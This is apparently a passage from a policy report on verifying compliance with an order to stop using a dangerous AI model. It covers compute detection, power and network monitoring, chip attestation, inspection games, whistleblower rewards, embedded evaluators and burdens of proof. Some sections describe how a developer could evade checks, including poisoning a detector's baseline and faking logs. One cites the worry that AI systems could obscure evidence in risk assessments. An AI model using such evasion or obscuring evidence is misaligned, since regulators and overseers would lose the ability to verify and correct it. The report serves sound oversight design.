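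Enforcement gets harder over time even if these methods do not get worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Satellites usually find a site with 10,000 H100s but probably miss one with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary computing shrinks. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones are less affected, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually.

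Running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than training it did. At mid-2025 prices, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so a thousand would cost about $31 million, excluding the building and electricity. A developer that valued secret use at $10 million a day, as in the running example, would recover the price of the chips in just over three days, so the cost of a hidden site would not deter it much. Finding staff to build the site and keep quiet about it would probably be harder than paying for it.

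#### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's attempt to end Bitcoin mining shows how computing can continue in secret instead of stopping. Miners run specialised computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward in the currency. The Chinese authorities began closing mines in May and June 2021. According to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July and August. It rose to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022.

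The zero was almost certainly wrong, because a fifth of the world's mining could hardly have been rebuilt in China within a month. Cambridge got its data from mining pools, groups of miners that combine their work and share the rewards. The pools located their members by internet address, so a miner who connected through a server abroad appeared to be abroad. The Cambridge researchers thought some miners had probably hidden their location at first and later stopped bothering. But much of the mining did stop for a time. The total rate of mining, which anyone can estimate from Bitcoin's public records, fell by more than a third that summer.

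China's ban has not ended mining there. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the industry tracker Hashrate Index put China's share of mining at 14% at the end of October, and the data company CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%. These figures also depend on uncertain assumptions about where miners are.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than training a large AI model. Each mining machine can work on its own with a slow internet connection, so an owner can scatter the machines among farms, factories and small power stations. Training needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, which favours large sites. Running a finished model is closer to mining in how easily it can be hidden, since a few racks in an ordinary building might be enough.

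An AI regulator would also have less information than the Cambridge researchers had. Bitcoin's records show how much mining is happening in total, even when nobody knows where. There is no such public total for AI computing, so a regulator could not tell from worldwide figures whether a shutdown had reduced the amount of computing. The most useful lesson is to distrust a sudden fall to zero when those who are supposed to stop can influence the measurement.

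### Computers that stay on

If the developer is allowed to keep its computers running, inspectors have to find out what those computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose checking compliance with a ban on large training runs in two stages. Inspectors would first exclude computers that could not take part in such a run, because there are too few of them or they have the wrong kind of chip, and then check the rest.

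The first stage saves a lot of work and spares people with small computers from inspection. It becomes less reliable as developers get better at training one model across several sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips, each too small to cause concern, could together do the work of one cluster of 100,000. In the running example, exclusion would achieve very little because any of the 20 sites could run a finished model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise says that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

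In the second stage, the developer tries to show that its chips were too busy with permitted work to have done anything else. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days, and inspectors confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours equal 500 chips running all month, which is far too little for a leading training run but might be plenty for a few hundred engineers using a banned model. Even the 95% is open to dispute, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A job may therefore take 50% more operations than the developer lists, and a dishonest developer could claim such repetition to cover secret work.

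#### Network traffic

Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data at every step, while those that answer questions in text can work in small groups and send out little more than the text. Inspectors can therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between them. The groups can still serve customers but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors can check the cables and switches without reading any code, which makes this one of the most practical methods for stopping a training run. However, it would interfere with services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

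Slow connections could make a banned model's weights harder to move. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months instead of minutes. But slow connections would not stop anyone from using the model inside one group.

Baker and colleagues also describe devices that copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the job the developer declared. Inspectors could learn much more from such devices than from a speed limit, but researchers still have to work out how to build them and analyse the data they collect.

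#### Power measurements

A chip's electricity use varies with its work, sometimes in a recognisable pattern. Inspectors could record the pattern while the chip does approved work and later look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip. He clamped a sensor around its power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work (answering requests and standing idle), then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

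These results are impressive but come from a very small setup. The model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in leading models, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips. That rate is uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, and a regulator could combine readings from many chips before acting. But the method still needs much more development before anyone could base a fine on it. Scher and Thiergart had expected it to be ready within two years, and two years later Kimpson found no earlier experimental test of this kind.

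The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If it omits a permitted activity, the detector raises constant alarms and the inspectors notice the mistake. But if the developer slips some forbidden training into the recording, the detector may classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can guard against this by running a known training job and checking that it sets off the alarm. Kimpson found, however, that a corrupted detector can sometimes pass this test and still miss hidden training.

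A meter at the edge of the site would be simpler to install than thousands of sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a site's electricity use, which rises and falls about once a second during a large run as the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Their method follows that rhythm even when it drifts. Using two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Disguised training was harder to detect from a few minutes of readings, but a full day of readings still revealed most of it, and the most effective disguise made training much more expensive. These results come from simulated data, and no one has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre, where other equipment may have a similar rhythm.

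Both studies aimed to detect training. In the running example, the developer must stop using one model but is still allowed to train others. Meter readings may be almost the same when the banned model is answering questions as when a permitted model of similar size is. Meters at all 20 sites would therefore give much the same readings whether or not the developer had complied, and the regulator's confidence would remain at about 85%.

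#### Cloud providers and chip attestation

If the developer rents computers, the cloud provider can measure how busy the chips are, how much memory they use and how much data they exchange. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whose work Kimpson describes, used similar readings from nine types of chip to tell training from other work with 98% accuracy, though accuracy fell below 50% for the disguise that was hardest to detect. The provider's measurements are useful evidence because it controls the instruments and gains little from a customer's violation. But to tell which of two similar models was running, the provider would probably have to look at the customer's private files, and many customers who have broken no rules would object.

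In attestation, the regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only its own secret key can produce. The reply can include a fingerprint of the software the chip has loaded. Its timing can also show roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away.

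The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another machine can then impersonate the chip. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart could not establish how well it would resist a determined attack. According to the draft treaty's commentary, chip-based monitoring that could withstand a capable state is two to five years away. Attestation is also a poor way to check that a chip has been powered down, because a chip that does not respond may still be running with its network cable unplugged.

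#### Re-running part of a declared job

Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that inspectors could check a training run by repeating small parts of it. The idea built on earlier methods for proving that someone had trained a particular model. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data and settings it used.
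2. The chips occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they are working on, which inspectors can later compare with the developer's records.
3. Inspectors choose a short stretch between two saved versions and repeat it on computers they trust.
4. If they start from the earlier version and arrive at the later one, the developer probably did the work it described.

Repeating 1% of a run takes only about 1% of its computing. This partial rerun can show that chips were busy with a permitted job, which helps establish that they were not continuing a forbidden one. By itself, it cannot show that no other chips were in use.

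The main difficulty is that inspectors need the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, and a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. Rival countries might take years to build such a data centre. A domestic regulator has an easier option, because it can send inspectors to the developer's premises to read the code and repeat the work there, though they must make sure the developer has not rigged the machines. Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that more access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

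To adapt the method to the running example, inspectors could take questions from a permitted model's logs, run them again on that model and compare the new answers with the logged ones. If the banned model wrote the logged answers under the permitted model's name, many should not match. Small numerical differences between runs can also change the same model's answers, so the test needs some tolerance. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control those differences.

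A careful developer could log answers from the permitted model while its engineers used the banned one. It would then need computing for both, so the site would use more chip-hours than the logged work required. The six checks that Baker and colleagues describe are largely independent, so a trick that defeats one leaves evidence that another can detect. They are less independent if they all start from the developer's own list of sites, because they will all miss any site not on it. In the running example, the secret use is at two listed sites, so the inspectors could find it by comparing answers and chip-hours, provided they examine the right jobs there.

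## How likely inspections and insiders are to find a hidden violation

Comparing a site's logged answers with fresh ones takes days of expert work, so the regulator in the running example may have enough staff to inspect only some of the 20 declared sites. Suppose it picks five at random while the developer secretly uses the banned model at two of the 20. The chance that inspectors miss both is

*(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.553*.

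The first fraction is the chance that one of the two sites is among the 15 that nobody visits. The second is the chance that, if so, the other is among the remaining 14 unvisited sites. Inspectors therefore have about a 45% chance of visiting at least one site in violation, slightly less than the 50% needed to deter this developer. A sixth visit would raise the chance to 52%. Ten visits would raise it to 76%, and 16 would be needed to reach 95%.

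Other evidence can make up the difference more cheaply. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that an insider reports the violation and a 30% chance that electricity records reveal it. The violation stays hidden only if all three sources miss it, so the combined detection probability is

*1 − (0.553 × 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.69*.

Inspecting nine sites, with no other source of information, would give the regulator about the same 69% chance of finding the violation. With a penalty of $20 million a day, that chance would deter a developer for whom secretly using the system was worth up to $13.8 million a day.

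### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation at a site they visit, that the three sources are independent, and that the hidden use takes place at declared sites. It also assumes that the developer cannot predict which sites inspectors will visit. The chances for insiders and electricity records are invented, and 30% is probably too high for the records, because a banned model uses about as much power as a permitted one of similar size.

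| Situation | Inspections alone | All three sources |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 45% | 69% |
| Electricity records reveal nothing | 45% | 56% |
| Inspectors recognise a violation at only half the offending sites they visit | 24% | 57% |
| The developer fits all the secret use into one site | 25% | 58% |
| The developer learns which sites inspectors will visit and clears them | 0% | 44% |
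| The secret use is at an undeclared site | 0% | 20% |

The combined chance of detection stays above 50% under several of these failures but falls to 50% or below under the last two. Keeping the choice of sites secret is therefore worth more than sending better-trained inspectors, and it costs almost nothing. Undeclared sites are the worst case, because only the insider can reveal them.

Independence is harder to judge. A developer careful enough to disguise its electricity use will probably also choose discreet staff. Suppose half of all violators are careful, and neither insiders nor electricity records ever expose them. Among the careless half, insiders expose 40% and electricity records expose 60%, so the averages are still 20% and 30%. The combined detection probability across all violators falls only slightly, from 69% to 66%. But it is 87% for careless violators and 45% for careful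 ones, so the penalty no longer deters the careful ones, and a regulator that looked only at the average would miss this.

Repeating the inspections helps if the violation continues. A second draw of five sites a month later would raise the chance that inspections alone find the violation to 69%, and a third would raise it to 83%. Sites that inspectors have already visited should stay in the draw, because otherwise the developer could move its secret use to one of them as soon as the inspectors left.

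### The inspection game

The analysis so far has ignored how the developer's behaviour affects the regulator's. A regulator that expects compliance would rather save the cost of an inspection, and a developer that expects no inspection has more reason to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its simplest form, an inspection always finds any violation and prevents the harm. The developer's gain from cheating is *g* and the penalty is *F*. An inspection costs the regulator *c*, and an undetected violation causes harm *L*.

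| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer gets 0, regulator loses *c* | Both get 0 |
| Developer violates | Developer gets *g − F*, regulator loses *c* | Developer gets *g*, regulator loses *L* |

If *F* is larger than *g* and *L* is larger than *c*, neither side can settle on one predictable choice. If the regulator always inspected, developers would comply, and the regulator would want to stop paying for inspections. Once it stopped, developers would cheat, and it would want to inspect again. In the stable outcome, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its choice.

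A developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when its gain from cheating, *g*, equals the expected penalty. If the penalty is *F*, this happens when the regulator inspects at the rate *g/F*. The regulator is indifferent about inspecting when the cost of an inspection, *c*, equals the expected harm from not inspecting. If a missed violation does harm *L*, this happens when developers violate at the rate *c/L*. When many developers are under similar orders, the regulator inspects a share *g/F* of them and a share *c/L* cheat.

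In the running example, a violation that would last 30 days brings a gain of $300 million and a penalty of $600 million, so the regulator inspects in half of all cases. If a full inspection costs $3 million and avoids $60 million of harm, 5% of developers cheat. Doubling the penalty cuts the inspection rate to 25% but leaves the violation rate at 5%. The higher penalty deters developers at first, but the regulator then inspects less, until cheating is as attractive as it was before. Halving the cost of an inspection, by contrast, cuts the violation rate to 2.5%, because the regulator becomes willing to inspect even when it thinks cheating is unlikely.

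#### Announcing the inspection rate

A regulator can escape this result by announcing its inspection rate in advance and keeping to it. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better this way. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir explain the idea, called inspector leadership, in their 2002 survey of inspection games.

Suppose the regulator publicly commits to inspecting slightly more than half of all cases. Cheating then loses money on average, so a developer that cares only about its average result complies. The regulator spends about $1.5 million per case on inspections and suffers no harm from violations, compared with an average of $3 million per case for inspections and undetected violations without the commitment. Doubling the penalty also becomes useful, because the regulator can then commit to inspecting just over 25% of cases, which halves its costs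 again without increasing violations.

A regulator's promise to inspect at a certain rate is hard to keep once developers comply, because every inspection then finds nothing and looks like a waste of money. Legislators who judge an agency by the violations it finds may cut its budget just when its inspections are working. A statute could set a minimum inspection rate and reserve the money for it. To show that it has not skipped difficult sites, the regulator could choose sites by lot, leave the sealed list with a court before the deadline, and publish it after the inspections. It should announce how often it inspects but not where or when.

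Real inspections miss some violations. In the running example, visiting five sites in every case would give only a 45% chance of detection, so inspections alone would not be enough at any announced rate. But if the insider and electricity sources are always operating, they give a 44% chance without any visits. The regulator would then need to make its five visits in only about a quarter of cases to reach the 50% threshold. In practice it should inspect more often, because the threshold depends on what secret use is worth to the developer, which the developer knows much better than the regulator does.

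### Employees who report violations

The chance of an insider's report depends heavily on how many people know. If 20 employees know about the secret use and each independently has a 1.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 20%. If 300 know, it is about 96%. A developer can therefore lower this risk by telling very few people, but it then gets less use out of the model.

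Employees do not decide entirely independently whether to report a violation, because colleagues may have the same loyalties and own stock in the same company. Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

#### Rewards

Money can give an employee who would otherwise stay silent a reason to report a violation. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In the running example, a 30-day violation would bring a $600 million fine and a reward of $60 million to $180 million. The reward might outweigh even the value of a senior engineer's shares in the developer.

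When the fine grows every day, a reward of this kind gives the employee a reason to delay reporting. Each day of waiting adds between $2 million and $6 million to the reward, while the banned model keeps running. The regulator could avoid this by basing the reward only on the days before the employee learned of the violation and the first week afterwards. It would also need to pay the reward from its own funds if it might never collect the fine.

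Large rewards may also attract false reports. Suppose 80 out of 100 developers comply and 20 cheat. If insiders report 20% of the cheats, and 2% of the compliant developers are reported by mistake or out of malice, more than a quarter of all reports will be wrong. The regulator should therefore use a report to decide where to inspect rather than as grounds for a fine. If the report names a site, inspectors can go there directly instead of choosing a site at random.

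#### Protection

Employees also need to believe that reporting will not end their careers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

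The public record does not show which account is right, and a company has good reasons to stop staff from sharing its secrets. But the dispute may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, because they cannot tell whether they are allowed to. A shutdown order can remove that doubt by naming an official to whom any employee or contractor may report a violation, making the report lawful even if it contains trade secrets, and requiring the developer to tell all its staff about the arrangement on day 0. The order should also allow anonymous reports, although inspectors will find it harder to ask anonymous informants follow-up questions.

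### Research that leaves little physical evidence

Insiders matter even more when an order restricts research as well as the use of a model, for example by forbidding further work on a dangerous training method. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes many more chips, so the later stages of such research are easier to find.

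Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for an international agreement. He divides them into four groups and ranks each group informally by weighing costs against benefits.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Scher's first choice | Possible use in a shutdown case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Finding use at undeclared sites |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | AI-assisted review of code | Finding programs that still call the banned model |
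| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Finding results of forbidden research in a successor model |
| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Very little, because the model already exists |

An AI program can review far more code than inspectors can, and it can report only suspected violations, so inspectors need not see the rest. However, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer submits all its code and that nobody has tricked or sabotaged the program. Scher rates interviews and whistleblower reports as much easier to introduce, since neither needs new technology.

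Several of the other mechanisms are weaker. A developer could file statements from at least five employees in different divisions, which would be cheap but, in Scher's view, ineffective against a highly competent violator. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff, although an unreliable result might still prompt a closer look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. In the inspection game, this amounts to an announced inspection rate of zero, and a government that expects the rate to stay at zero has little reason to fear these inspections.

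AI may also make insiders less useful over time. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research that people do now, so a secret project could need computers but few human experts. If the developer in the running example needs five engineers instead of 20, and each has the same 1.1% chance of reporting, the chance of a report falls from 20% to about 5%. The remaining evidence would be in logs and code, which is one reason Scher recommends automated monitoring for known companies.

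He also warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblowing carries little of this risk because it collects information only when someone chooses to speak. Monitoring every researcher's computer is much riskier, so a regulator should monitor only the teams that worked with the banned model and stop when the case closes.

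### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

A resident inspector can watch ordinary work for months, rather than the few days a visiting inspector gets. If a resident has a 5% chance each week of noticing that engineers still use the banned model, the chance of noticing within 13 weeks is about 49%, slightly better than five site visits. However, the weekly figure is a guess, and a resident who misses the signs in the first month may keep missing them. Since engineers can use a model from anywhere, a resident is better placed in their office than in the data centre.

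In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar pledge to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, although the purpose was to assess safety rather than enforce orders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses the model internally. A regulator checking a ban on internal use has the same reason to want an inspector inside the company.

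The two companies have kept their promises to different degrees. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving such access. OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
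|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected safety tests |
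| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to information from staff unless Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

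The details about METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of its September commitment. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. METR will also work at OpenAI, examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the voluntary start, but also concludes that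 the programme does not fulfil the commitment. OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time, and Transluce plans to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

#### What an evaluator could find in a shutdown case

METR would have a reasonable chance of noticing forbidden internal use at Anthropic, because it can use internal systems and talk to staff. The chance would be smaller at OpenAI. If an employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story. An engineer therefore could not safely report secret use to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.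 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

If an approved engineer told Apollo that colleagues were still using a banned model, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how that limited its conclusions. A regulator could then send inspectors, so the rule would delay discovery more than prevent it. Transluce's terms would be a greater obstacle, because a model withdrawn from customers but still used secretly by its developer might count as internal-only. Transluce could still report the secret use to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

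Evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers described this limitation in their own report. A team checking a month of job records from 20 sites would face a similar problem.

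These evaluators work under private agreements, so a regulator cannot assume that they will report a violation to it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the problem is a forbidden use of a model, it would give the developer time to stop and remove the evidence. A shutdown order could therefore require the developer to let evaluators report violations to the regulator immediately.

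### Confidentiality and capture

Outsiders who see enough to detect a violation will also see valuable secrets. METR had broad access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a project separate from the embedded programme. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

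The conflict should be less severe in a shutdown case. The public needs to know whether the developer loaded the listed weights after day 28, and an evaluator can answer that without describing how the model works. The regulator can read the full evidence in private. If the developer disputes the finding, a judge can examine the confidential parts in a closed hearing.

An evaluator who depends on a developer's money, goodwill or future invitations may become reluctant to report bad news, even without explicit pressure, a problem known as capture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although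 OpenAI provides office space and computing resources and approves the staff who take part.

Evaluators that refuse payment still face some pressure, because a company can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. Yet METR has published an unwelcome conclusion while working with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reporting that a developer had secretly broken the law would be a much harder test of an evaluator's independence, since the finding could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

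The regulator can reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them through a levy on all large developers and moving them to another company every year or two. It can also bar them from taking a job with a developer soon after inspecting it. But after each move, an evaluator needs months to learn how the new company's systems work and must rely on its engineers for explanations in the meantime. Assigning each company two evaluators whose terms overlap would preserve some of that knowledge, and a developer would have to win over both.

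## Deciding when the date has passed and the evidence is incomplete

After inspectors and evaluators report, the regulator in the running example has to decide how to treat the developer without knowing whether it obeyed. Suppose the regulator has barred the developer from releasing any new model until the case is closed. This hold stops a developer that is still using the banned model from turning its head start into a product, but it also delays a developer that has fully complied with the order.

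### How much doubt is too much

Let *p* be the probability that the developer is still violating the order, *W* the cost of wrongly acting against a compliant developer, and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Keeping the hold does harm only if the developer has complied, so its expected cost is *(1 − p)W*. Lifting the hold does harm only if the developer is cheating, so its expected cost is *pM*. The regulator should keep the hold when *pM* is larger than *(1 − p)W*, which is the same as

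*p > W/(W + M)*.

Above that threshold, the regulator should treat the order as unmet. *W* includes the sales the developer loses while its new model is delayed, and the loss to customers who could have used it. *M* includes the danger that led to the order and the encouragement a successful violation gives other developers. To set the threshold, the regulator needs only the ratio of *M* to *W*. If *M* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

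In the running example, 14 of every 94 developers that sign a certificate are violators. A signed certificate therefore leaves about a 15% chance that the developer has not complied, so the hold stays. Checks with a 69% chance of detecting a violation would expose about ten of the 14, leaving roughly four violators among the 84 developers with clean results. If a developer's results are clean, the chance that it has not complied falls to about 5%, and the regulator can accept that it has complied and lift the hold.

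If *M* is thirty times *W*, the threshold falls to 1/31, or about 3%, and the same clean checks are not enough. The regulator would need a detection probability of at least 81%. If the insider and electricity evidence stayed the same, inspectors would have to visit nine of the 20 sites instead of five.

The result also depends on what the regulator believed at the start:

| Belief in compliance before any evidence | Doubt after a signed certificate | Doubt after clean checks as well |
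|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 13% |
| 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 90% | 7% | 2% |

With a 10% threshold, a regulator that starts out 60% confident that the developer has complied would keep the hold even after clean checks, while one that starts at 90% would lift it based on the certificate alone. If developers could predict this, a trusted developer could cheat without fear of an inspection. The regulator should therefore finish the inspections it has announced, however much it trusts the developer.

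The figures in the last column assume that any secret use happens at a declared site. If it is elsewhere, a regulator that started at 80% would still have about 12% doubt after clean checks.

### Who sets the two costs

The developer knows best what a delay would cost it, but has an incentive to exaggerate. Officials tend to give that cost too little weight, because the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, while few people will notice a product that arrived three months late. Legislators can limit both biases by setting thresholds for different kinds of danger before any case arises. They might choose 10% for a model that helps with fraud and 3% for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

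There is also an argument of principle for leaving this choice to elected legislators. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Someone who sees that risk will set *M* far higher than an engineer who considers it far-fetched, and inspections cannot settle their disagreement.

Legislators still need evidence about how dangerous a model is, and most of it comes from the developer. Perez points to a further problem, which Anthropic acknowledges in its own safety policy: once AI systems automate research, they might do much of the work behind risk assessments and might be able to obscure evidence. Anthropic proposes holding such assessments to very high evidentiary standards, but Perez considers this a poor answer to a system that can obscure the evidence.

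As an alternative, California's state government recommended in November 2026 that independent testers examine models throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The testers would give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state would then have an estimate of the danger that did not come from the developer, although the testers would still depend on the developer for access. The proposal needs legislation to take effect.

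### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For a fine, the regulator should carry that burden. In most American civil cases, the party making a claim has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a 15% chance that a developer didn't comply falls far short of that. If the regulator fined every developer in the example that signed a certificate, it would punish 80 compliant developers along with 14 violators.

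For a precaution such as the hold, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has the logs and the staff, and the regulator has already shown that the model is dangerous enough to justify an order. The developer need only reduce doubt below a threshold that the regulator announced in advance.

A regulator can impose a precaution on less proof than a penalty requires. A penalty punishes a violation, so the regulator has to establish that the violation happened. A precaution, such as a hold, limits the harm in case the developer is cheating, and the regulator can lift it as the evidence improves. This distinction protects developers only if the precaution is much milder than the penalty, since a two-year hold could cost a compliant developer more than the fine.

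Evidence that a model is dangerous is also different from evidence that its developer has disobeyed an order. Under California's proposal, officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. That standard is sensible for issuing an order, but if officials also needed compelling evidence of secret use to keep a precaution in place after the deadline, the precaution would lapse whenever a developer hid its violation well.

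Existing law may not allow a precautionary hold based on 10% doubt. As Perez notes, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until a case is decided. A regulator that had to ask a judge to extend the hold could therefore lose, so a statute would have to set the lower standard explicitly.

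Some researchers propose chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to justify each renewal. Perez cautions that this works only as well as the evidence behind the renewals and the judgement of whoever grants them.

### Refused access and missing records

An adverse inference treats a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt its case. Its weight depends on how often an innocent party would fail in the same way. Suppose that, among developers that have signed a certificate, 10% of violators and 2% of compliant developers refuse to let inspectors into a site. If the regulator initially put the chance of a violation at 15%, a refusal raises it to 47%. Lost records are weaker evidence because honest companies lose them too.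 If 20% of violators and 10% of compliant developers are missing a week of logs, the missing logs raise the chance from 15% to only 26%.

Either figure would justify keeping the hold, but not a fine for using the model. The regulator can fine the developer for the refusal itself, which is easy to prove.

An adverse inference from missing records is fair only if the developer had a duty to keep them. If no law or order required the developer to record which employees used the model, and it never did, the lack of records should not change the regulator's doubt about whether it complied, because compliant developers and violators would both lack them. The regulator therefore has to impose the duty to keep records before it needs them.

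A developer may also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as protecting legal advice or its customers' private conversations. The regulator should then offer narrower access. An inspector could read the records on the developer's premises, or an independent expert could answer one question about them without copying anything. Accepting one of these offers gives no ground for suspicion, but a developer that rejects them all makes the inference that it is hiding something much stronger.

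#### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction of weapons

After the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and surrender them for destruction under international supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of them without inspectors present or adequate records, which left it without evidence it later needed.

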